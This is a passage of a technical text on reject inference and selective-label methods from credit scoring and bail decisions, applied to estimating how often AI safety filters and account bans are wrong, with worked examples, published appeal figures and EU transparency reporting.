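To imitate stricter lenders, the researchers built an acceptance model from the Scottish applications and applied it to those from England and Wales. When the model accepted only the safest fifth, there was more to gain from including rejected applicants in the training data. Training on the accepted applicants gave an AUC of 0.7821, against 0.8049 for training on everyone, but reweighting reduced it to 0.7374. Crook and Banasik called extrapolation "both useless and harmless". It classified 69.8% of applicants correctly, compared with 70.2% for a model that ignored the rejected applicants and 73.7% for one trained on everyone.

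Most of that gap came from the cut-off. When the researchers moved it to match the true share of bad borrowers among all applicants, the model trained on the safest fifth classified 72.6% correctly. Knowing that share helped more than any of the methods they tried. An AI company can similarly estimate how much of the content it blocks breaks the rules by having people read a random sample of it. *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2007) reports that the bivariate probit also captured only a small part of the modest improvement available in these data.

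In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues tested their self-training method on 59,593 applications to Kreditech, a German company making small consumer loans. The company had granted 1,967 of the loans without scoring the applicants, and 66% of these borrowers defaulted, compared with 39% of borrowers accepted in the usual way. On the unscored loans, the AUC was 0.8007 when the researchers ignored rejected applicants, 0.8063 with ordinary self-training and 0.8070 with their version. They calculated that their method would prevent about 60 defaults for every 10,000 loans.

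An AUC of 0.80 measured on 1,967 loans has a standard error of about 0.01, which is larger than the gain. Comparing methods on the same loans reduces this uncertainty, but the researchers tested significance using repeated random draws from those loans, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

Their stronger result is for lenders without such a sample. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad raised the AUC on accepted applicants from 0.7297 to 0.7332, but lowered it on the unscored loans from 0.8007 to 0.6797. Across models with different settings, rankings on accepted applicants and on unscored loans had a correlation of only 0.01, so choosing a model by its results on accepted applicants would have been little better than choosing at random. The researchers proposed judging a method by whether the new model drops known defaulters from the accepted group more often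 than it drops good customers. This measure had a correlation of 0.41 with performance on the unscored loans.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compared more methods on the same loans and named the lender, Monedo. All results below are for the unscored loans. The last column is an average over policies that accept the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| How the model treats rejected applicants | AUC | Defaults among those it would accept |
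|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Labels them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman model | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Improved self-training | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The older methods made little difference or did harm. The researchers' own method cut defaults by 1.8 percentage points, and most of its advantage came from leaving out rejected applicants who were either too different from the accepted ones or too similar to them. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* describes a newer method that also uses outlier detection and labels only the most confident cases.

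In simulations where they knew every label, Kozodoi and colleagues' method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy that a lender loses by training only on accepted applicants. It helped when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants. The Heckman model did better only when people overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions, and it did very badly when they overrode few or none. A safety filter that blocks 0.05% of traffic accepts 99.95% and may have no manual overrides, so neither method is likely to improve its average accuracy much. Average accuracy is also a poor measure here, because almost all of it comes from requests that the filter passes.

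Guessed labels helped the researchers more in evaluating a model than in training one. For each rejected applicant, they took the probability of default from a past scorecard and drew a random label with that probability. They calculated the new model's performance on the accepted and rejected applicants together and averaged the results over many draws. The typical error in the estimated AUC fell from 0.123 with accepted applicants alone to 0.011, and the error in the estimated default rate fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. They estimated that better evaluation could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents for better training.

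The evaluation worked because the lender's old scores were a reasonable guide to the people it had rejected, which the researchers could confirm only with the 1,967 unscored loans. Without such a check, a model can get worse over repeated retraining without anyone noticing. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy in a retraining loop while its recall collapses.

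### One filter, five score bands

Suppose an AI company runs a chemistry service with an input filter that scores prompts from 0 to 100 and blocks those scoring 60 or more. Reviewers have labelled the responses to the prompts that passed. The company wants to know how many of its 1,000 blocked prompts would have led to responses that break the rules.

| Filter's score | Prompts | Decision | Responses that break the rules |
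|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 60,000 | Passed | 1% |
| 20–39 | 30,000 | Passed | 3% |
| 40–59 | 9,000 | Passed | 9% |
| 60–79 | 600 | Blocked | Unknown |
| 80–100 | 400 | Blocked | Unknown |

The rate triples from each band to the next. If this continues, it will be 27% in the lower blocked band and 81% in the upper one. But the three known rates also fit a quadratic curve exactly. They rise by 2 points and then 6, so the next increases on that curve are 10 and 14 points, which gives 19% and 33%. A logistic regression fits each known rate to within 0.1 points and gives 24% and 49%. Finer score bands might let the company rule out one of these curves, but there would always be others that fit the known rates below 60 and give different estimates above it.

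Applying a cut-off to the extrapolated rates exaggerates the disagreement between the two curves. If the company labels a prompt as a violation when its predicted rate is above 50%, it labels all 400 prompts in the top band as violations under the tripling curve and none under the quadratic curve.

Reweighting can't use these bands because none of the prompts above 60 passed. The company could merge the top three bands, which contain 9,000 passed prompts and 1,000 blocked ones, and weight each passed prompt by 1.11. This assigns the 9% rate of the near misses to everything the filter blocked. With parcelling, the company might double the logistic estimates.

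| Method | Rate at 60–79 | Rate at 80–100 | Estimated violations in 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting with merged bands | 9% | 9% | 90 |
| Extrapolation, quadratic curve | 19% | 33% | 246 |
| Extrapolation, logistic regression | 24% | 49% | 340 |
| Extrapolation, tripling curve | 27% | 81% | 486 |
| Parcelling, logistic estimates doubled | 48% | 98% | 680 |

From the same 99,000 labelled responses, the company could conclude that it wrongly blocked 910 prompts or 320.

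Self-training wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the added labels would support whichever curve the company had guessed. If it started from the tripling curve, the model would confidently label the highest-scoring prompts as violations, and refitting would keep the curve steep. If it started from the quadratic curve, the model would confidently label few prompts as violations and would label many as safe, so the curve would stay shallow.

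The Heckman model corrects nothing in this example. Every prompt that scored below 60 was certain to pass, so λ is zero for all of them. No hidden factor influenced the filter, so estimating outcomes for the blocked prompts is ordinary extrapolation. The model could be useful if staff sometimes overrode the filter after reading a user's explanation, but the company would have to record those decisions and the reasons for sending a case to staff.

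A company that still has the blocked prompts doesn't need these methods to answer the question. It can generate the missing responses in a closed system and have reviewers label a random sample. With a sample of 200, the margin of error would be at most about seven percentage points, far less than the range in the table. Reject inference is more useful when the company has deleted the text but kept the scores, as Anthropic's retention rules allow.

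If the labels recorded outcomes, the last column of the first table would be mostly empty even for passed prompts, so the company would have no reliable curve to extend.

### What could replace another lender's records

Lenders can sometimes learn what happened to applicants they rejected. Crook and Banasik describe work by Ash and Meester, who used credit-bureau records of how rejected applicants had repaid other lenders. For a sample of business leases, this method predicted the share of bad cases considerably more accurately than a model trained only on accepted applicants. In *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques*, a 2013 presentation from the credit bureau Experian, Etimova, Gregory and Marcheva reported that results with bureau data varied with the lender's rejection rate.

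For labeling rejected applicants, a bureau's record of repayment is much more valuable than its score, because the record is an outcome and the score is another model's prediction. In the 2024 comparison, using bureau scores to label rejected applicants did slightly worse than ignoring those applicants.

An AI company can easily get something like the score. It could send a blocked chemistry question to another provider's model, check whether that provider's filter passes it, and have reviewers label the response. This would provide an independent classification and possibly a complete answer, which would help with policy labels, but it would show only what the other model writes. If the two filters were trained on similar examples, they might also make the same mistake.

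The equivalent of a repayment record would be evidence of what the user did after getting an answer elsewhere, and the other provider usually doesn't have that evidence. Even if it did, the companies would have to identify the same person in both companies' records. Credit bureaus can match borrowers by name and address, and lenders report missed payments in standard forms. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address, and users may reword the question or reasonably object to companies sharing their conversations. The companies would also have to exchange some of the most dangerous requests they receive.

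Matched records would still be selective. If the second provider answers only the milder half of the requests the first one blocked, its records contain no outcomes for the other half. Users who try another provider may also differ from those who don't. The nurse might find the cleaning protocol in a manual, while an attacker might try five more chatbots.

Signals from other text might help without supplying a label for each case. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, used language models to extract signals from customer-service conversations. A signal must be related to the missing outcome and, once the outcome and the recorded characteristics are known, unrelated to whether the outcome is missing, but it doesn't have to predict the outcome accurately. In partly simulated tests, the signals narrowed the range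 of possible answers by about 89%. An AI company might try this with a user's later conversations, but being blocked could change what the user writes next, and the signal would then fail the second condition.

### Near the threshold and far above it

The three curves in the chemistry example disagree much less near the threshold. At a score of 60, the quadratic curve gives a violation rate of 13.5%, the logistic regression 14.8% and the tripling curve 15.6%. At 90, they give 33%, 49% and 81%. A company that wants to raise its threshold slightly can therefore learn something from prompts that were nearly blocked, if the violation rate changes smoothly with the score.

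*SR-Fraud* (2026) tested this kind of local estimate on payment fraud. The system used cases at one risk level as a proxy for blocked payments at the next level up when deciding which payments to release. When the researchers reran the choice with the true labels, the system released the same type of payment, but in a slightly narrower band. Compared with an existing model that didn't change over time, recall rose by 12.3 percentage points with the proxy and 15.0 with the true labels. The researchers note that this agreement doesn't show what would have happened with any individual blocked payment.

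For a safety filter, it is less certain that the violation rate changes smoothly with the score. Attackers may adjust their prompts until they score just below the threshold, so prompts there could contain more violations than those scoring slightly higher. Prompts on different topics can also get similar scores. If most prompts at 58 are about explosives and most at 62 are about hospital cleaning, the violation rate could fall as the score rises.

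For content scored far above the blocking threshold, the estimated label depends almost entirely on the model that supplies it. Harris (2024), in *When Does "Cloning" Work for Reject Inference?*, argues that inferred labels add information only if the model that produces them has information the final model lacks. For example, labels from a large classifier that reads a user's whole history could add information when training a small classifier that sees only one prompt, but a filter that labels the content it blocked only reproduces its earlier decisions.

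In the retraining example, the filter gave the hospital-cleaning questions a 12% chance of breaking the rules, but only 2% did. If the company evaluated the filter using random labels drawn from those scores, as Kozodoi and colleagues did for rejected borrowers, it would count about 120 violations in every 1,000 questions instead of 20. Repeating the draw 10,000 times would make the average more stable but no closer to the true count.

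The same difficulty arises in a much larger system at eBay. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud filter on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones, using reward code written by a language model. For approved payments, the reward was based on actual fraud reports. For blocked payments, it was based on the newest fraud model's score. The filter was rewarded for blocking payments that scored above a threshold and passing those that scored below it, with the threshold set between 0.45 and 0.70 depending on the type of buyer. It therefore learned to agree with the newest model about blocked payments, whose outcomes were not available to either model.

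Over four later months, this filter's dollar-weighted precision was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points higher than that of a version trained only on approved payments, depending on the level of recall. At 80% recall it was more precise in all four months, but at 90% it was less precise in three of them. Blocked payments never receive fraud labels, so these figures describe only payments that went through. They are evidence that the extra training helped on that traffic, but they can't show whether the newest model was right about the 3.91 million payments that eBay had blocked.

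## Bounds on the share of wrongful blocks

Reject inference replaces each missing label with a guess, and in the chemistry example different guesses gave very different answers. Worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest values a rate could take, given the observed data and every possible set of unseen labels. They show what a company can conclude from its records without adding assumptions.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran applied this idea to surveys with missing answers in 1953 and then abandoned it because the results were often very conservative. The economist Charles Manski took it up again in 1989 and built a research programme on it.

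### Seen and unseen cases

Let W = 1 if a block was wrong and W = 0 if it was right. Let R = 1 if somebody has reviewed the block and R = 0 if nobody has. Then

P(W = 1) = P(W = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1) + P(W = 1 | R = 0) × P(R = 0).

As in Hand and Henley's objection, the only unknown on the right is the rate for the unseen cases, P(W = 1 | R = 0). It must lie between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible share of wrongful blocks, and setting it to 1 gives the highest:

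lowest = P(W = 1 | R = 1) × P(R = 1)

highest = lowest + P(R = 0)

The upper and lower bounds differ by P(R = 0), the share of blocks that nobody reviewed, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes for missing data in general. If a company has reviewed 60% of its blocks and found 10% of those wrong, between 6% and 46% of all its blocks were wrong.

More traffic wouldn't narrow the interval, because this kind of uncertainty is distinct from sampling error. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, stresses this distinction.

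The same missing labels can leave one error rate almost known and another completely unknown. In the invented table of a million exchanges, suppose the company has labelled all 999,500 that passed, finding 100 violations, but none of the 500 that were blocked. The filter's false-positive rate is then between 0 and 0.05%, because even 500 mistakes would be few compared with the 999,400 allowed exchanges that passed. Its recall is between 0 and 83%, reaching 83% if all 500 blocked exchanges were violations. Its precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

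These bounds concern policy labels. No block has an outcome label, so for outcomes P(R = 0) is 1, and the share of blocks that prevented no harm could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

### 11.4 million banned accounts

Appeals provide some observed outcomes, because the company reconsiders each appealed decision. Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. The last two columns of the table below give worst-case bounds on the share of all bans that were wrong, assuming Anthropic decided every appeal correctly.

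| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% | 96.9% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% | 95.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% | 96.5% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% | 96.9% |

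For the latest period, the lowest possible share of wrongful bans is 42,000 out of 11.4 million. The highest possible share also counts all 11,002,000 bans that nobody appealed as mistakes.

The interval barely changes even when the data change a lot. Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and overturned bans about 25-fold, yet the upper limit moved by less than half a point. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that researchers who report only bounds can miss relevant information, since two very different datasets may produce the same bounds. A company should therefore publish the success rate of appeals alongside the bounds.

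These figures count banned accounts rather than blocked messages. A filter can block one question from somebody who keeps the account for years, and Anthropic also bans people for reasons unrelated to any filter, such as opening an account from an unsupported location. The August 2025 edition of the figures mentioned only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The page gives a single total for all of these, so some of the wrongful bans may be mistakes about where a user lives.

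The totals also don't link each appeal to a ban. Some appeals from early 2026 may concern accounts Anthropic banned in 2025, and somebody banned in late June may have appealed in July. One person may have appealed twice. HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, finds a similar fault in reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, where companies often report decisions and complaints as separate totals with no link between them.

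Some appeal decisions may be wrong. Anthropic had upheld, or not yet decided, 356,000 appealed bans. If a tenth of those bans were mistakes, the lower bound on the share of wrongful bans would nearly double, to 0.68%. The upper bound would rise only to 97.2%, because it already includes everyone who didn't appeal among the wrongly banned.

### Who appeals

The 10.6% success rate for appeals can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because the people who appealed chose to do so and aren't a random sample of those banned. To appeal to Anthropic, a user has to log in with the banned account and fill in a form. Some people will do this because they know they did nothing wrong, and others because they have paid for a subscription or depend on the service for work.

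An error rate estimated from appeals is probably too high. A student banned by mistake has a good reason to appeal, while a spammer with 500 banned accounts has little reason to, because opening new ones is easier. But the estimate could also be too low. The student may assume that nobody reads appeals and move to another chatbot, while the spammer writes a script that appeals every ban.

The published totals fit all of these possibilities. Each row below gives exactly 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successes from 11.4 million bans, again assuming correct decisions:

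| Share of bans that were wrong | Wrongly banned users who appeal | Rightly banned users who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.8% | 3.2% |
| 10.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 6.2% |

The true share is below 10.6% only if wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal than rightly banned ones. Anthropic's totals are not enough to determine whether they are, so 10.6% could be too high or too low.

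Social media companies have the same problem with much larger numbers. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examines Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content in late 2024, which roughly doubled from the previous quarter to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta acted against at least some more innocent content, but declines to calculate precision from appeals because willingness to appeal varies between people and groups.

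The number of successful appeals gives a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. Meta's minimum more than doubled, but its total removals also doubled, so the minimum as a share of all removals may have barely changed. Outside experts whom Facebook commissioned in 2019 urged it to publish reversal rates, but warned that these "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy".

### Assumptions that narrow the interval

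The weakest useful assumption for a safety filter is that the violation rate doesn't fall as the score rises. In the chemistry example, 9% of the responses to prompts scoring 40 to 59 broke the rules. If the rate is at least as high for the 1,000 prompts blocked at the threshold of 60, at least 90 of them would have led to violations. At most 91% of the blocks were therefore wrong, which is only slightly tighter than the 100% bound without the assumption.

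The assumption is more useful when reviewers can read some of the blocked prompts. Suppose they establish that 24% of the 600 prompts scoring 60 to 79 would have led to violations, but the company has deleted the 400 that scored higher. Without the assumption, between 46% and 86% of the 1,000 blocks were wrong. With it, at least 24% of the deleted prompts would also have led to violations, so the upper limit drops to 76%.

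The assumption that the violation rate rises with the score is plausible on average for policy labels, since a filter whose scores didn't track violations would be useless. It can still fail for particular topics, as with the hospital-cleaning questions, or just below the threshold, where attackers adjust their wording. The assumption is much weaker for outcome labels, because the highest scores may go to blunt requests from teenagers testing the chatbot, while a capable attacker disguises the request and scores lower. Anthropic publishes no scores for its bans, so outsiders can't apply the assumption to them.

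A different assumption does apply to the bans: appealed bans are wrong at least as often as the others. The error rate among unappealed bans is then at most 10.6%, and so is the rate for all bans. This assumption about who appeals narrows the interval by nearly nine-tenths, from 0.4–96.9% to 0.4–10.6%. It is reasonable if most banned accounts belong to people running them in bulk, but less so if many belong to casual users who were wrongly banned and left without appealing.

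Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a more flexible approach. They start from the gap between unseen and seen rates among cases with the same recorded characteristics:

δ(x) = P(Y = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

If δ(x) is zero everywhere, the labels are missing at random. If δ(x) can take any value that keeps the unseen rate between 0 and 1, the result is the worst-case bounds. An analyst can choose limits between these extremes, for example by assuming the unseen rate is between half and twice the seen rate. This is a form of sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a conclusion changes as an assumption weakens.

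For Anthropic's bans, "seen" means appealed. If unappealed bans are wrong G times as often as appealed ones, the overall share is

10.6% × (0.035 + 0.965 × G),

where 0.035 and 0.965 are the shares of bans with and without an appeal. Letting G run from one half to two gives 5.5% to 20.7%. Letting it run from one fifth to five gives 2.4% to 51.3%.

The right range can't be determined from the data, so it often helps to ask how large G must be before a conclusion fails. Fewer than half of the bans were wrong unless unappealed bans were wrong at least 4.9 times as often as appealed ones. More than 1% were wrong unless unappealed bans were wrong less than a sixteenth as often. The first exception is hard to defend, because wrongly banned users would have to be far less willing to appeal than rightly banned ones. The second is quite plausible if bulk accounts make up most of the total.

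Rambachan and colleagues call such a turning point a breakdown value. They calculated one from 372,346 personal-loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded about a third of them, and 2% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. A credit score trained on funded loans had a mean squared error 24% larger for applicants below the median income than for those above it. That gap persisted as long as unfunded applicants were assumed to be less than 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same characteristics.

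Even assuming no hidden differences, the score had about the same AUC for both groups. Its AUC across all applicants was 0.637 under that assumption, but could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705 if unfunded applicants were allowed to be up to 1.5 times as risky. At the low end, the score would be only slightly better than guessing.

Their method multiplies the rate among seen cases of the same kind, so it requires overlap, meaning that some cases of each kind must be seen. It therefore can't be applied to requests that a fixed threshold always blocks. The problem is milder for the bans, where the holders of some kinds of account may never appeal.

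Rambachan and colleagues also derive bounds from a proxy, a rougher label available for every case. A lender might use whether an applicant defaulted on another loan. Anthropic could have a language model judge all 11.4 million bans and assume that it agrees with the correct answer as often for unappealed bans as for appealed ones. In an invented example, the model agrees with 95% of appeal decisions and marks 3% of unappealed bans as wrong. Under that assumption, 5% of its labels for unappealed bans are mistaken, so the true rate of wrongful bans among them is between 2% and 8%. The lower figure applies if every ban the model marked as wrong was in fact correct and another 2% were wrong. The interval for all bans is then 2.3% to 8.1%.

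The weak point is the assumption of equal agreement. Appealed bans come with an explanation from the user and may include more borderline cases, so a model could be less accurate on them than on identical spam accounts. But it could be more accurate on appeals if the explanation includes information that nobody could infer from the chats.

### Reading 1,000 bans that nobody appealed

A random audit would replace these assumptions with evidence. Suppose Anthropic drew 1,000 bans at random from the 11 million without an appeal, and reviewers judged them as they would a sample of blocked exchanges. If they found that 20 were wrong, or 2%, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrongful bans among the 11 million would be about 1.3% to 3.1%.

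To get the rate for all bans, Anthropic would multiply these figures by 0.965 and add the 0.37% from successful appeals. This would give an estimate of 2.3%, with an interval from 1.6% to 3.3%, or roughly 185,000 to 380,000 wrongly banned accounts. If reviewers found no mistakes, the upper limit would be about 0.7% by the rule of three.

| What the analyst relies on | Lowest share wrong | Highest share wrong |
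|---|---|---|
| Correct appeal decisions only | 0.4% | 96.9% |
| Unappealed bans wrong one fifth to five times as often | 2.4% | 51.3% |
| Unappealed bans wrong half to twice as often | 5.5% | 20.7% |
| Appealed bans wrong at least as often as the rest | 0.4% | 10.6% |
| A model's labels, equally accurate on both groups | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Random audit with 20 wrongful bans in 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |

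The half-to-twice interval doesn't overlap with the audit's, so an analyst who had chosen the half-to-twice interval would have reported a fairly narrow range that excluded the true share of wrongful blocks. The worst-case bounds would have included the true share, and the assumption about appeals would have held.

Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months, so the audit of 1,000 bans would have added about 0.25% to the caseload. The audit's remaining uncertainty is ordinary sampling error, and reading 4,000 bans would roughly halve it.

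Missing records could widen the bounds again. If reviewers could judge only 900 of the 1,000 bans because the other chats were gone, and 20 of those 900 bans were wrong, the rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Even before allowing for sampling error, the interval for all bans would run from 2.3% to about 12%. Auditors also don't hear from the user. A biologist's appeal might include a link to a university page, but an auditor who has only the chats may uphold the same ban, so the audit could undercount mistakes.

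### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires online intermediaries, except most small firms, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. The report must include the number of complaints, how many decisions the company reversed and, for automated moderation, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error".

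The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that the literal meaning, correct decisions divided by all decisions, is unsuitable when violations are rare. They also noted that the Act doesn't specify which data or whose judgement a company should measure against. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) addresses part of this criticism. Its reporting template, compulsory since July 2025, requires companies to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each classifier.

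The share of wrongful blocks by policy label is one minus precision, which appeals can't provide. Davy argues that the Act mostly requires counts and that the accuracy figures so far are essentially meaningless. The template includes the right measures, but companies choose their own sample and judges and only have to describe their method. It also includes recall "for automatically removed content", but recall can't be calculated from removed content alone.

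*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports that eight large platforms made on the new template, covering the second half of 2025. Most of the platforms reported nearly perfect scores. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015.

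If YouTube's three figures describe the same data, about 1.1% of the content broke the rules and the automated system caught 15 of every 10,000 violations. A system that removed nothing would have had the same accuracy, 98.9%. The precision implies that about 14% of automated removals were wrong, but outsiders can't tell how reliable that estimate is without details of the sample.

Even the total number of actions can be unreliable. YouTube reported 29.95 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms for user content, while the EU's database of individual decisions contained 0.17 million. If users had won 10,000 appeals, the minimum share of wrongful actions would be 0.03% based on YouTube's total and 6% based on the database's.

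OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT among other services, describes human oversight of automated tools but gives no error rate. It refers readers to the completed templates for figures. According to the letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service and counts several actions against one piece of content separately, so dividing reversals by actions could make mistakes look rarer than they are.

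Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act, from May to December 2025. Its overview describes classifiers built from Claude models, matching of images against known abuse material, and blocking of illegal web addresses in search results, but gives no accuracy, precision or recall for any of them. Anthropic reported its figures in a separate spreadsheet, which it says it completed as far as was "applicable and reasonably practicable" because the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. A precision figure in the spreadsheet wouldn't necessarily describe the filters on ordinary conversations, because the report's scope is limited.

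Davy hopes regulators will get better measures through the Act's stricter rules for very large platforms, which include risk assessments, independent audits and access for researchers. Those rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Anthropic calculated that it was well below that number in the six months to October 2025, so the rules didn't apply to it.

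## Comparing stricter and looser filters

A looser filter lets through some of the requests that a stricter one blocks, so reviewers can read the complete answers. Suppose an AI company is replacing its chemistry filter. For a week, one data centre still runs the old, strict version while another runs the new, loose one, and the company sends each request to whichever data centre is less busy. Each handles 10,000 chemistry prompts, and reviewers label every response that passes. The figures are invented:

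| | Passed | Blocked | Violations among those that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90 |
| Loose filter | 9,600 | 400 | 150 |

The loose filter passed 600 more prompts, and reviewers found 60 more violations. About 10% of the extra prompts led to violations, so about 90% of the strict filter's extra blocks were over-refusals according to the policy labels. The two data centres received different prompts, so the 10% estimate is partly due to chance, and the true violation rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The company still has no labels for the 400 prompts that the loose filter blocked.

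### Contraction

This comparison covers only filters that the company has already run. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced contraction, a way to test a new model on old decisions. The method relies on some judges being more lenient than others, and on courts assigning cases to them more or less at random.

In an invented example, the most lenient judge in a court heard 1,000 cases and released 900 of the defendants. An analyst wants to know how a model would perform if it released 800 out of 1,000. Contraction takes four steps:

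1. Take all the cases of the judge with the highest release rate.
2. Set aside the 100 defendants whom this judge detained, since their outcomes are missing.
3. Rank the 900 released defendants by the model's predicted risk and remove the 100 riskiest, as if the model had detained them.
4. Count the failures to appear among the remaining 800.

If 72 of the 800 released defendants failed to appear, the failure rate is 7.2% of all 1,000 cases. The analyst can compare this with a stricter judge who also released 800 of 1,000 similar defendants. If 104 of those 800 failed to appear, the judge's rate is 10.4%, so the model did better at choosing whom to detain.

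The method can't test a release rate above 90%, because the analyst would then need outcomes for people whom even the most lenient judge detained. The result also depends partly on that judge. If the judge saw something in court that revealed some of the 100 detained defendants to be especially risky, the model's measured failure rate is lower because of information the model never had. Contraction can't test the model's decisions on any of those 100 whom it would have released.

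*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges' bail decisions, using the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges along with other methods. In one simulation, relying on the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants jailed, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges might care about more than the total number of crimes, so the paper also checks other outcomes, and it finds that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. An AI company would need a similar check, since a new filter could let through 40 fewer violations overall but one more recipe for a nerve agent.

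Later work on bail also gives companies a reason to evaluate how well staff do when they override a filter. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations.

The company with two data centres could use contraction to test a third filter that would block 700 prompts in 10,000. It would take the 9,600 prompts that the loose filter passed, remove the 300 that the third filter scores highest, and count the violations among the other 9,300. If 50 of the 150 violations remained, the third filter would pass 300 more prompts than the strict one but 40 fewer violations. The company couldn't test a filter that blocks only 200 prompts, because it has no labels for the 400 that the loose filter blocked.

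### Using several decision-makers at once

Contraction uses the records of one decision-maker. Chen and colleagues use everyone's, by treating the assignment of cases as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes a decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Let Z be the judge or filter that handles a case, and let U be whatever influences the decision or the outcome but isn't in the record X. Z is a valid instrument under three conditions:

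- Among cases with the same X, the chance of release depends on Z.
- Among cases with the same X, Z is unrelated to both U and the true outcome.
- Z affects the label in the data only through the decision and the true outcome.

The data centres meet the first condition because their filters have different thresholds, and the second because requests go wherever there is spare capacity. The third always holds with selective labels, because the label is the true outcome if the case passes and is missing if it doesn't.

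These conditions aren't enough to calculate the violation rate exactly. Chen and colleagues also require that, among cases with the same X, hidden factors that make the decision more sensitive to the choice of decision-maker don't tend to go with a higher or lower chance of a violation. With two filters, the rate is then

P(Y = 1 | X) = [P(D = 1, Y = 1 | X, loose) − P(D = 1, Y = 1 | X, strict)] / [P(D = 1 | X, loose) − P(D = 1 | X, strict)],

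where Y = 1 now means a violation. The numerator is the increase in observed violations, and the denominator is the increase in prompts that pass.

An analyst who knew only which filter handled each prompt would calculate a violation rate of 60/600, or 10%, for all chemistry prompts. That rate is impossible because it would mean 1,000 violations in 10,000 prompts, and there could be at most 550 under the loose filter, counting the 150 that reviewers found and all 400 prompts that it blocked. The 10% is correct only for the 600 prompts on which the filters disagree. The extra condition fails because these prompts are riskier than most of the others.

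If the company recorded a score for every prompt and both filters use that score, the analyst can apply the formula separately at each score. Between the two thresholds, the strict filter blocks every prompt and the loose one passes them all, so the formula reduces to the violation rate that reviewers found. Above both thresholds, both filters block everything and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The data De-Arteaga and colleagues used has much the same problem with calls that hotline workers almost never investigated, because comparing workers reveals little about cases they nearly all reject.

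Chen and colleagues give three situations in which the extra condition would hold: the record contains everything that helps predict the outcome, the hidden influences on decisions are independent of the hidden influences on outcomes, or a hidden factor changes the chance of release by the same amount no matter who decides. They consider these restrictions too strong for many real cases, so they also derive bounds that don't require them.

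Each decision-maker's records give a lowest and highest possible violation rate, as in the worst-case bounds for unreviewed blocks. Cases are similar across decision-makers, so the true rate has to fall within every interval. The strict filter's records give 0.9% to 10.9% and the loose filter's give 1.5% to 5.5%, so the combined range is 1.5% to 5.5%, which is no narrower than the loose filter's alone. Suppose a third data centre runs a filter trained on different examples, which blocks 500 of 10,000 prompts and passes 200 violations. Its records give 2% to 7%, which narrows the combined range to 2% to 5.5%. A filter can therefore narrow the range even if it blocks more than the loosest one, provided that it blocks different prompts.

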